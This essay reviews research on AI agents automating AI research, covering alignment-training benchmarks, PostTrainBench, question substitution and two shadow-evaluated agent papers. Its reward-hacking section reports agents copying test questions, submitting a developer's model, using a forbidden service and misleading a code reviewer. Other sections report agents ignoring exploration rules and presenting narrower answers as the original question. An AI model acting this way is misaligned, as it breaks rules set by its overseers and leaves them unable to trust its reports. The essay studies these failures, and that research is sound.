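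Scores rose on all ten. The best method closed 96% of the headroom for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request so the model will comply. It closed 39% for concealing uncertainty and 26% for sycophancy. These gains on well-known problems are useful, although most of the measured failure remains in the last two.

The agents also did better than human researchers under the same scoring. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the headroom and the agents' best method closed 67%.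 For sycophancy, the best human idea closed 12% and the agents' best method closed 26%. On three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

This comparison favours the agents for two reasons. The humans never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents tried about 150 methods and learned from each result. The agents' figure is also the highest of many noisy scores, which makes it too high on average. So Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest. The result still shows how much a cheap and rapid score helps. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and the score let the agents use that difference to make more attempts.

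In the weak-to-strong experiment, two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23, according to Anthropic. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over another five days and reached 0.97, closing most of the gap that PGR measures. Their model use and training cost about $18,000. The humans' result was the baseline for the comparison, and the agents had far more working time, so the figures don't show which side would have done better with equal effort.

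On PostTrainBench, the best agent in March 2026 scored well below the official models, but later agents have closed much of the gap. The table combines results from Rank and colleagues with a later comparison in *TrainExplorer* (2026), and adds the share of the gap closed.

| System | Weighted average (%) | Share of gap to official models |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5 | 0 |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 0.24 |
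| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2 | 0.36 |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.2 | 31.7 | 0.55 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 0.58 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 0.66 |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 0.72 |
| Official models | 51.1 | 1 |

In the second row, showing a base model a few worked examples, without training it, closes about a quarter of the gap, largely because base models often give correct answers in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. The latest scores are higher, so they probably reflect more than better formatting.

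TrainExplorer and Claude Code used the same model, GLM-5.2, but their scores differ by more than seven points because of their scaffolds. General-purpose agents tend to start with a familiar training method and then adjust its details. TrainExplorer first lists possible strategies from more than 300 papers, then changes one component at a time to see its effect. It switched strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several other systems that raised their scores by adding structure to the loop. Even with a fixed metric, agents evidently benefit from help in deciding what to try.

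In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues report less encouraging results. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the baseline supplied with the task in only 1 of 15 evaluations. In one run it surpassed the withheld solution of a Spotlight paper from ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference, so it could sometimes do well, but not reliably. The budget was small, and an agent with the resources of the alignment experiment might succeed more often.

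### Whether the gains carried over

An improvement on a metric answers the original question only if it also appears in cases the metric did not cover. To check this, Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

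The third check used Petri, a system that simulates difficult situations and judges how a model behaves over several conversation turns. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Petri is the most independent of the three tests because Chen and colleagues had not used it to choose anything, whereas they had used the secret benchmark to choose which leading methods to examine further.

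Two of their other experiments show how easily a score can diverge from the behaviour it is meant to measure. In one, agents worked on only one benchmark at a time and the result did not generalize, so the proxy was useful only with several different benchmarks for the same failure. In the other, agents could submit only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. These methods matched or beat the usual ones on the score for both failures tested. Under Petri, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy, and the score showed neither difference.

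Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a production-grade model. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after its full training, closed 72%. This time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. The agent was also optimizing for the ten failures being tested, while Anthropic had to train the released model for many other things. The result shows that a small dataset can close much of the gap on a known audit, but not that it could replace the rest of the alignment training. Chen and colleagues say that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment.

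The gain in the weak-to-strong experiment largely disappeared when the method was tried on a production model. The agents had developed it using two small models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a short summary of the research, the method improved a production version of Claude Sonnet by only 0.5 points. The Decoder likewise reported that the results had vanished in production. The improvement was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance, although the test doesn't prove that the method has no effect. Hundreds of hours of trials may have fitted the method to the two Qwen models and their data. According to *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*, another summary, the experiment used one family of chat datasets for training and ordinary testing, and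 two other datasets for testing on unfamiliar material. Those two datasets could be used to check whether the method worked only on familiar examples, but checking whether it depended on the Qwen models required testing it on a different model.

The main limitation of PostTrainBench is that each trained model has to do only one thing. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, a test of whether a model can write correct instructions for software tools. Google's own assistant version scored 67%, but Google had also trained it for conversation, programming, safety and many languages. Rank and colleagues conclude that the agents can beat human engineers on narrow targets, but that this does not mean they can produce a versatile assistant.

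Epoch AI describes the overall score as a reflection of broad post-training competence. That reasonably describes the agent, which has to handle 28 different combinations, but each combination produces a specialist model. Testing whether an agent can build a good assistant would require scoring one trained model on all seven benchmarks, and preferably on others that the agent did not know about.

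### High scores by unintended routes

A metric can also fail through reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing the work the metric was meant to measure. On PostTrainBench, agents are not allowed to train on test questions or replace the base model with another one. Rank and colleagues had a language model check the agents' code and gave any run that broke these rules the score of the untrained model.

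In one group of runs, this check produced 23 warnings about five agents. Some agents had copied test questions into the training data. Opus 4.6 had studied which test items its model got wrong and created training examples to target those weaknesses. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's own assistant model and stated this in a code comment. In another case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with a particular service, then did so several hours later. Rank and colleagues suspect that the restriction was by then no longer in the text the model could see.

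Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent of March 2026, also received warnings most often, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as evidence that more capable agents are better at finding forbidden routes. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with a similar score and received no warnings, so capability alone does not explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues made cheating harder by hiding all test examples from the agents and checking every method's code before training. They still confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better random result. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer about a prohibited plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a final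 result. The low rate is reassuring, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Which answers a metric can find

Researchers still have good reasons to accept a proxy task. A fixed metric is objective and repeatable, and testing a bad idea takes half an hour of computing and perhaps no human time. A fixed metric can also make automated research safer. Chen and colleagues take up an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers are dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may miss their errors. When a benchmark measures whether a method has worked, the agent has less opportunity to persuade a human with a plausible but mistaken argument.

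Much useful AI research may also be of this kind. Making a training program faster is close to a complete goal, and a developer who already knows that a model can be jailbroken mainly needs a way to prevent it. If most progress comes from many such improvements, as Anthropic argues, agents could speed up a large part of the field without choosing a research question.

In the alignment experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups reached similar scores. This is good evidence that agents need no human direction to choose a method once the goal is fixed. But people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the way of combining them, so the result doesn't show whether agents would have chosen the right failures or the right tests.

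When a metric replaces the question, human judgment moves into the design of the metric, where later readers may overlook it. On PostTrainBench, another language model grades creative writing and medical advice. An agent can raise these grades like any other score, but like reviewers' ratings, they depend on a judgment of quality, in this case one made by a single model.

A fixed metric gives no credit for some useful answers. In the alignment experiment, an agent submits a trained model and receives a score. If the agent discovered why models conceal their uncertainty, and why the last 61% of the headroom was so hard to close, those findings might be more useful to researchers than another method, but they wouldn't raise the score until the agent used them to produce a better-scoring model. The same is true of a discovery that the benchmarks measure the wrong behaviour. An agent also can't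 improve its score on a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues consider this limitation important for future models, whose most dangerous failures may be new or rare.

Agents can also explore only a narrow range of the answers that the metric allows. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had generated itself, an approach from the existing literature. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This may not matter to a developer who wants a less sycophantic model, since scores rose anyway and the range of ideas had no clear relation to success. But a researcher who wanted to know which kinds of training reduce sycophancy would learn very little about any kind other than training on self-generated answers.

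## How an agent comes to work on an easier question

Without a fixed metric, an agent has to judge whether its intermediate results are good. It does this many times in a run, whenever it decides whether to continue or drop a line of work. When one line of work returns a clear number within minutes and another returns results that are hard to interpret, an agent can easily mistake the clear number for the more promising result. Du and Chung call one source of error "judgment misalignment", meaning that the agent and researchers in the field differ on what makes a result valuable.

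### How quick feedback steers a run

Suppose a researcher asks an agent why language models become less accurate in long conversations. The agent thinks of several explanations and tests each with a small experiment. One experiment examines the model's internal activity and produces forty plots with no obvious pattern. Another repeats the user's question at the end of the conversation, and accuracy rises from 61% to 66%.

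The rise in accuracy gives the agent an obvious next step, though it doesn't explain anything yet. The agent can reword the repeated question, move it or repeat it twice, and check after each change whether accuracy has risen again. To make progress with the plots, it would have to think of a better measurement without knowing whether one exists. By the next day it has a test script, results for 30 variants and a best score of 74%. Testing another variant takes little work, while going back to the plots would mean starting again.

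The agent was asked to explain why accuracy falls, but its results show how to raise it. When it writes its report, it therefore presents the gain as evidence that models lose track of what the user wanted. This may be true, but the agent never tested it against another explanation. The original question is still in the title and every number is correct, so a reader could easily miss that the agent answered a different question.

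Automated systems have produced reports that look better than the work behind them. According to *Agon* (2026), which describes a large automated research system, the writing stage produces manuscripts that resemble normal academic prose but "collapse under close inspection". In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to produce a machine-learning paper with six agents that covered the stages of research. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. One recurring problem was "overexcitement", in which the system declared success despite obvious failures.

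### The streetlight effect

Du and Chung compare the preference for easier questions to the streetlight effect, which means searching where progress is easy to see instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. The man says he lost them in the park but is looking here because this is where the light is. In *Streetlight Effects*, Khurana (2023) treats the effect as one of the psychological biases that influence what scientists choose to study.

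Working on an easier question can be reasonable. If the original question can't yet be answered, a researcher may learn more from a nearby one that existing methods can answer. The choice becomes a mistake when the researcher ignores how unlikely the easier question is to help answer the original, or reports the work as if it had addressed the original.

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that the effect can arise even among rational people with accurate information. In their model, a group chooses among projects of unknown value over two rounds. After the first round, everyone sees what the chosen projects paid, and each person can then pick a known project or try a new one. Several people can pick the same project without reducing one another's payoff.

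A project has a low value *L*, a medium value *M* or a high value *H*, with probabilities *p<sub>L</sub>*, *p<sub>M</sub>* and *p<sub>H</sub>*. Now suppose that everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth *M*. Each person will choose it over an unknown project if

*M* − (*p<sub>L</sub>L* + *p<sub>M</sub>M* + *p<sub>H</sub>H*) > *p<sub>H</sub>*(*H* − *M*).

The left side is what a person expects to lose in the first round by exploring, and the right side is what they expect to gain from it in the second.

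For example, suppose projects are worth 0, 5 or 10, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and everyone knows of one worth 5. An unknown project is worth 3.5 on average, so a person who explores gives up 1.5 in the first round. They have a 0.2 chance of finding a project worth 10, which would add 5 in the second round, so the expected gain is 1. Everyone therefore takes the known project twice and receives 10 in total. If nobody had known about it, five people could have tried five different projects and then all moved to the best one, for an average total of about 11.7 each. The information about the known project was accurate, but it left people worse off on average because nobody explored.

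Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested the prediction on people in an online experiment with five options. Revealing a medium-value option reduced the group's payoff by 5% and its chance of finding the best outcome by 56%. Revealing a low-value option had no significant effect. Records of genetic research on 3,864 diseases showed a similar pattern. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 than for those where all early leads had been poor.

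A fairly good early result can therefore harm a search more than an early failure. But the explanation depends on people who each pay for their own exploration and share what they learn, so it fits a single agent less well than a group of agents that must each produce a paper. In the numerical example, one person with two further rounds to use a discovery would expect to gain 2 by exploring, more than the cost of 1.5. A single agent with most of its budget left should explore too, unless it wrongly believes the run is nearly over or misjudges what it might find.

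### Attribute substitution

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) describe how a person working alone can come to answer an easier question, a process they call attribute substitution. Someone who has to judge one property of a thing instead judges a related property that comes to mind more easily, usually without noticing.

In an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read a description of a fictional graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent, orderly and fond of science fiction but wrote dully. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group ranked the same fields by how likely he was to study them. The second group should have considered how many students each field has, especially as the description supposedly came from unreliable personality tests. Instead, they answered as if the question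 were about resemblance, and their ranking was almost identical to the first group's, with a correlation of 0.97.

Attribute substitution happens when a property is hard to assess, a related property comes easily to mind, and deliberate thinking fails to correct the substitution. An agent with an open-ended question is often in a similar position. It can't directly assess the scientific value of a result, but it has an accuracy score available, and a reviewer may check the score without asking whether it bears on the question.

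The comparison is better at describing what agents do than at explaining why they do it. A person substitutes one property for another within a single judgment, perhaps in a few seconds. An agent may change the question over hours or days, and its log often includes the decisions that led to the change, such as dropping a hypothesis after one failed experiment. An agent's substitution can therefore be easier to trace than a person's.

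### Six kinds of substitution

An agent can replace several different parts of a task.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| An easier quantity to optimise | Asked how recurrent networks represent time, agents try to improve the networks' memory. |
| A convenient dataset for the real one | Asked for an alarm that detects harmful changes in data, an agent tests it on artificial changes. |
| A crude measure for a vague concept | Asked to measure how verbose a model's personality is, an agent counts words from a fixed list. |
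| A simpler implementation for the planned one | When a training program keeps timing out, an agent runs a simpler method. |
| "It cannot be done" for "do it" | Asked to build a detector, an agent argues that no such detector could exist. |
| A claim narrowed until no reviewer can object | Asked whether a method makes models more honest, an agent concludes that one small model did no worse on one test. |

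The memory example comes from Du and Chung's runs. Kirgis and colleagues observed the artificial data, the word list and the claim of impossibility in theirs.

*Agon* describes a case where a training program timed out and the system concluded that the method took too long, so it switched to a simpler implementation. The program might instead have had a bug. A reader of the results could then conclude that the planned method performs poorly, even though nobody had run it properly. Trehan and Chopra found the same problem and call it "implementation drift under execution pressure".

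An agent can also replace part of the plan with a default when nothing has gone wrong. *Agon* reports, as Trehan and Chopra do, that models fall back on what was common in their training data. In *Agon*, these defaults include software libraries and conventions, even where the project requires something else. An agent might likewise pick a dataset because many papers use it, without considering whether it suits the question.

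Narrowing a claim is harder to criticise, because each revision makes the claim more accurate. An agent may start by claiming that a method makes language models more honest. A reviewer objects that the agent tested the method on only four benchmarks, so the agent names them in the claim. Another objects that it tested only one model, so it names the model too. A third points out that three of the four improvements could be due to chance, so the agent drops those three. The final claim is correct, but it covers only one model and one benchmark, so readers learn very little about honesty from it. A researcher who wanted to answer the original question would have used the objections to design a better experiment.

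Some of these changes are hard to find in the final paper. A poor benchmark, for example, can seem legitimate until someone compares it with the research question. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports a test in which a language model looked for methodological problems in the work of automated research systems. When the model saw only the paper, it was right 57.5% of the time about whether the system had chosen an inappropriate benchmark and 49% of the time about whether it had misused a metric, for instance by reporting the one that made its results look best. Both figures are about what guessing would achieve. When the model also saw the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 72.5% for benchmarks and 73.5% for metrics.

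### How weak tests discard good ideas

An agent often turns to an easier question after its experiments appear to rule out the harder one. Whether they do rule it out depends on their statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects an effect that exists. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

An agent has six independent hypotheses, each with a 0.3 probability of being true. It tests each one in a small experiment with a power of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Each experiment therefore has a 0.7 probability of missing the effect if the hypothesis is true, and a 0.95 probability of correctly finding nothing if it is false.

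A null result, in which the experiment finds no effect, can come about in two ways:

- The hypothesis is true and the experiment misses it: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
- The hypothesis is false and the experiment finds nothing: 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665.

The total probability of a null result is 0.875. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the hypothesis is true after a null result is

0.21 / 0.875 = 0.24.

The experiment should lower the agent's confidence in the hypothesis only from 0.30 to 0.24, which is almost no reason to abandon it.

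Suppose all six experiments produce null results. Each hypothesis is then false with probability 0.76, so the probability that all six are false is 0.76<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.19. The chance that at least one is true is about 81%, down from about 88% (1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup>) before the experiments.

With a power of 0.9, an experiment misses a true effect with probability only 0.1. After one null result, the probability that the hypothesis is true falls to

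(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 0.043.

After six null results, the chance that at least one hypothesis is true is 1 − 0.957<sup>6</sup>, or about 23%.

| | Power 0.3 | Power 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hypothesis is true after a null result | 24% | 4% |
| Chance that at least one of six is true after six null results | 81% | 23% |
| Chance of getting six null results | 45% | 11% |
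| Chance that a hypothesis is true after a positive result | 72% | 89% |

With weak tests, the agent would find nothing in almost half of its runs, and in about four out of five of those runs at least one of its hypotheses would have been true. For a standard two-sided test, raising the power from 0.3 to 0.9 takes roughly five times as much data, which an agent with most of its budget unspent can often collect.

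The calculation assumes that the experiments are independent. If the agent runs all six on the same artificial dataset, one flaw in the data could produce every null result, and the six together might show little more than one alone. Even six strong tests could not show that a goal is impossible, because they give no direct evidence about approaches the agent never tried.

Weak tests do the most harm when an agent tests its hypotheses from most to least ambitious and keeps the first one that gives a positive result. Even if the most ambitious hypothesis is true, a test with a power of 0.3 will fail to detect it 70% of the time. The agent will then discard it and move on to a less ambitious one.

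Less ambitious claims are also often easier to confirm with an experiment of the same size. A few dozen examples may show that training has changed a model's tone, but it could take thousands to show a change in how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. An agent that tries its best idea first and then moves down its list is therefore likely to end up with its weakest idea without having given its best a fair test. Kirgis and colleagues found this pattern in their runs. Starting with the best idea is sensible if the test is strong enough to justify dropping it.

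Human researchers make the same mistake about samples. Kahneman and Frederick recall a 1969 survey of 84 people at psychology meetings, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. The respondents placed too much confidence in small samples, although most could have found the correct answers with a quick calculation. Similarly, an agent may be able to calculate statistical power when asked but not do so before discarding a hypothesis.

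### What does not count as substitution

Working on an easier problem is often the best way to solve a hard one. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya advised people who are stuck to look for a related problem they can solve, then see whether its result or method helps with the original. One of Du and Chung's prompts similarly allows an agent to work temporarily on a smaller problem that seems likely to unblock the main task.

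Suppose an agent has to explain how recurrent networks represent time. It might begin with linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, because they are easier to analyse. If it then uses what it learned to study nonlinear networks, the linear case is a step towards the answer. The agent should be able to say in advance how the easier problem will help, and it has to return to the original question afterwards.

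If the agent runs out of time after the linear case, it can still report honestly by presenting the paper as a study of how linear networks represent time and stating that the nonlinear case remains open. The person who set the task can then decide whether the narrower result is useful. But if the title and conclusion present the result as an explanation of recurrent networks in general, the agent has substituted an easier question for the original one, even if an appendix mentions that all the networks were linear.

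Reward hacking always involves a score. For example, if these networks were scored on recalling earlier inputs, an agent could cheat by copying the correct outputs from a file. An agent may switch to an easier question without being scored or concealing anything. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed their agents' model calls and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the data didn't support them. Some of the collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, but Kirgis and colleagues reserve the term for deceiving the verifier into giving a high score to an unsupported result.

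The distinction matters because a paper that answers the wrong question may still pass a check for cheating. Substitution and reward hacking can also occur together. An agent might substitute a count of cheerful words for cheerfulness, then hack that measure by training a model to repeat "wonderful" in every sentence.

### Possible causes

Researchers have documented these behaviours much better than they have explained them. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about why the agents failed to change course. Their suggested explanations include short-sightedness, commitment to an early belief and a lack of creativity. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied one proposed cause alone and counted how often agents then answered an easier question. Du and Chung come closest, but they removed two safeguards at once.

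One possible cause is loss of context. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long run the scaffold replaces older material with summaries. A summary may keep the topic but omit a condition that made the question difficult. Trehan and Chopra list this loss of memory among the recurring failures they report. *Idea2Story* (2026) also links long runs to agents drifting from their intended direction, citing 2025 work by Arike and colleagues.

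Two comparisons in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggest that loss of context is not the main cause of the agents' failures. A software fault forced the scaffold to reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. Each agent lost some context at every reset, but both failed in the same ways. In a later run with a different model and scaffold, the agent reread a file of instructions on every turn and still showed many of the same problems. With so few runs, these comparisons can't rule out a smaller effect.

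Poor calibration is another possible cause. A well-calibrated agent is about as confident as its results justify. Kirgis and colleagues cite their earlier tests, in which frontier models became more accurate but remained poor at telling whether they had completed a task successfully. In the research runs, the agents' internal reviewer usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright. A harsher verdict might have persuaded the agents to start again. But the agents kept making small revisions even though the reviewer never accepted their papers, so better calibration might not have been enough.

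Agents may also misjudge how much they can do in the time left. On PostTrainBench, where the goal is a score, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. Agents can therefore stop early on closed-ended tasks too, but doing so may be more harmful on open-ended ones, because an agent that thinks it is nearly out of time has little reason to explore.

Language models also tend to accept the premise of a request. Kirgis and colleagues point to SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that remains difficult for models that do well on much more technical tests. In research, an agent might accept that a small experiment was a fair test because its notes describe it as one, or add the caveat a reviewer requests without considering whether to redesign the experiment. The weakness on trick questions is well established, but its connection to answering an easier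 research question is conjecture. Kirgis and colleagues also think that requiring a paper may have led one agent to write up a negative result.

Training on tasks with checkable rewards could encourage substitution more directly. Every training task in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) includes a procedure that scores any submission as a single number, and the agent may submit several times. *QUEST* (2026) generates questions for agents that search the web and write long answers. Its instructions call for an "open-ended" question, but suggest narrowing any topic that is too broad and require the question to be fully answerable from information already gathered. An agent trained only on such tasks would get no practice at recognising when the available evidence doesn't answer a question. It might learn to look for a score, or for a version of the question that it can answer.

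This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it. People also search where searching is easiest, without this kind of training, so the training can't be the only cause of the tendency. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training two copies of the same model, one only on tasks with a score or a guaranteed answer, and the other on those tasks plus questions that the available evidence cannot settle. They could then give both copies the same open-ended questions and have experts judge whether each report answers the question asked, without knowing which copy wrote it.

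## Two unpublished research questions given to agents

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. These were the questions examined earlier, about an alarm for TabPFN and a space of personality traits. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers the agents wrote. The logs show when each agent gave up on the harder version of its question and what it did with the remaining time.

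### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper. They wanted an alternative to automatic scoring, which excludes open-ended questions, and to blind peer review, which is unreliable. In 2025, for example, a paper by the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Sakana disclosed that it had submitted three papers, but another developer could generate dozens cheaply, submit them all and report only the acceptances. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. The two-committee NeurIPS trials mentioned earlier suggested that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

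An agent can't find the answer to an unpublished question on the web or remember it from training. The graders have also spent months on the question, so they can judge in detail whether the agent has made progress. But they know that an AI system wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own approach. Expert review takes days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers.

The original authors estimated how much computing an answer would need, and each agent received only one research question from the original paper.

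### The setup

Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Besides the $3,000 of model credit, GPUs and web access, each agent had a research log, could start subagents, and could check at any time how much money, computing and time it had left. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form.

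The agents were first given five days. As the deadline approached, both had submitted drafts that their own referee rated a "weak reject" and had listed what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to see the best the agents could achieve, so they added a sixth day. They intervened twice more, to patch a bug in OpenClaw and to ask for a more readable version of each paper.

Before the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues made two pilot runs on the same questions, using Opus 4.8 without reasoning. Those agents skimmed the literature and returned inscrutable papers within a few days. The researchers then gave the logs to Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, and asked it to improve the scaffold. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single example and swapped one rule for another without fixing the main problems. Adding reasoning for the main runs helped more, as those agents read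 the literature properly and wrote somewhat better.

### The TabPFN run by the clock

The agent had to design an alarm that sounds when TabPFN becomes materially less accurate on new data, and the alarm had to use something specific to this kind of model. The agent started with signals from inside the model, such as its attention to the labelled examples. The original authors thought these ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first attempts.

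Within 14 hours the agent had considered six approaches and rejected them all after failed experiments. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but it never went back to looking for a new one. Instead it argued that no such detector could exist and started writing a paper about this negative result.

The agent did much of the remaining work well. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When a test on a second model of the same type seemed to reverse the negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. It revised the paper through ten rounds of AI review and received a "weak reject" every time. It declared the work finished with 3.5 hours left, and Kirgis and colleagues granted the extension shortly before the deadline. It submitted the final version two hours before the new deadline, with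 59% of its model budget unspent.

The paper made two negative claims and one positive one. The first was that a detector cannot recognise concept shift, where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs look the same as before. To create such cases, the agent relabelled the outcomes. With *C* classes numbered from 0, it replaced each outcome *y* with

(*y* + 1) mod *C*.

With three classes, 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. Every prediction that was correct before is now wrong, although the inputs haven't changed. The detector doesn't receive the outcomes for new rows, so it has the same information in both cases and will raise an alarm equally often. The same argument applies to any detector and any model, so the claim could be established without experiments and isn't specific to TabPFN.

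The second claim concerned covariate shift, where a model's inputs change, as when a hospital begins to admit older patients. The agent claimed that signals from inside the model detected harmful shifts no better than methods that work with any model. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to this conclusion "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the experiments were probably right about those signals, but they didn't support a conclusion about signals the agent hadn't tried.

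The positive claim was about a detector that the agent built from the model's predictions alone. On artificial changes, it did better than two published detectors, Detectron and D3M. Nguyen called this the only respectable result in the paper, but noted that it became much weaker on real changes. The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a detector gives every batch of data an alarm score *s*, then, apart from ties,

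AUROC = *P*(*s*<sub>harmful</sub> > *s*<sub>harmless</sub>),

the probability that a randomly chosen harmful batch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The agent's detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, so its advantage over guessing fell from 0.26 to 0.10. A hospital using it would get the order wrong about four times in ten.

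The agent didn't compare its detector with Detectron or D3M on the real changes. The comparison on artificial changes is also uncertain, because the agent wrote its own version of D3M even though the original code was public. Nguyen thought the detector was essentially a method that other researchers had already published.

The detector also did not meet the assignment's central condition, because it uses only predictions and would work just as well with XGBoost. The agent had answered two easier questions: whether a few internal signals work, and whether a general-purpose detector can beat two others on artificial data. Nguyen gave the paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject", but praised its honest account of its limitations.

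### The Personas run

The agent with the personality question planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after about five hours without trying the other two. It had also planned to lead the paper with the claim that the traits it trained would carry over to untrained behaviours, but it dropped the claim after one early test found no effect.

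The agent then used far more computing to thoroughly confirm the negative finding, which was less interesting. It repeated the test on several Qwen models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and on Llama 3. It had given up its original, more ambitious claim after only a small test, and the extra computing would have been more useful before then.

The agent did accept unwelcome results. After its referee rejected the first draft, it ran the stronger experiments the referee had asked for. One of them gave a rival steering method the same training budget and overturned the paper's main claim. The agent's most serious attempt to change course came only at the end, during the added day, when it spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs. The test failed, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped.

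David Africa gave the paper 2 out of 6, a "reject". Africa thought the traits seemed hand-picked and that the paper never showed what its approach could do that existing methods couldn't. But Africa considered one result significant because it goes against what researchers on emergent misalignment would expect. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The agent trained models only on the style of such answers, and they picked up the style without the bad behaviour.

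The table compares the two papers. The spending figures come from R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, and the rest from Kirgis and colleagues.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
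| References, agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References, original paper | 52 | 69 |
| Model credit spent, of $3,000 | $1,130 | $1,235 |

Both papers ran onto a tenth page. NeurIPS allows nine, so it would have rejected them without review.

### The exploration gate and the unspent budget

The pilot agents had also committed to an approach too early, so in the main runs Kirgis and colleagues barred agents from starting to write their papers during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early in the run and later ignored them. The TabPFN agent kept exploring into the second day, but by then it had already chosen its main finding, about 40 hours ahead of its own schedule.

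The gate controlled when an agent could write, but the damage came from choosing a conclusion too early. An agent could choose its conclusion in the fifth hour and spend the next 43 checking it without breaking the rule. The exception was also weak because it relied on another model to judge when exploration was sufficient, and misjudging this was the agents' original problem.

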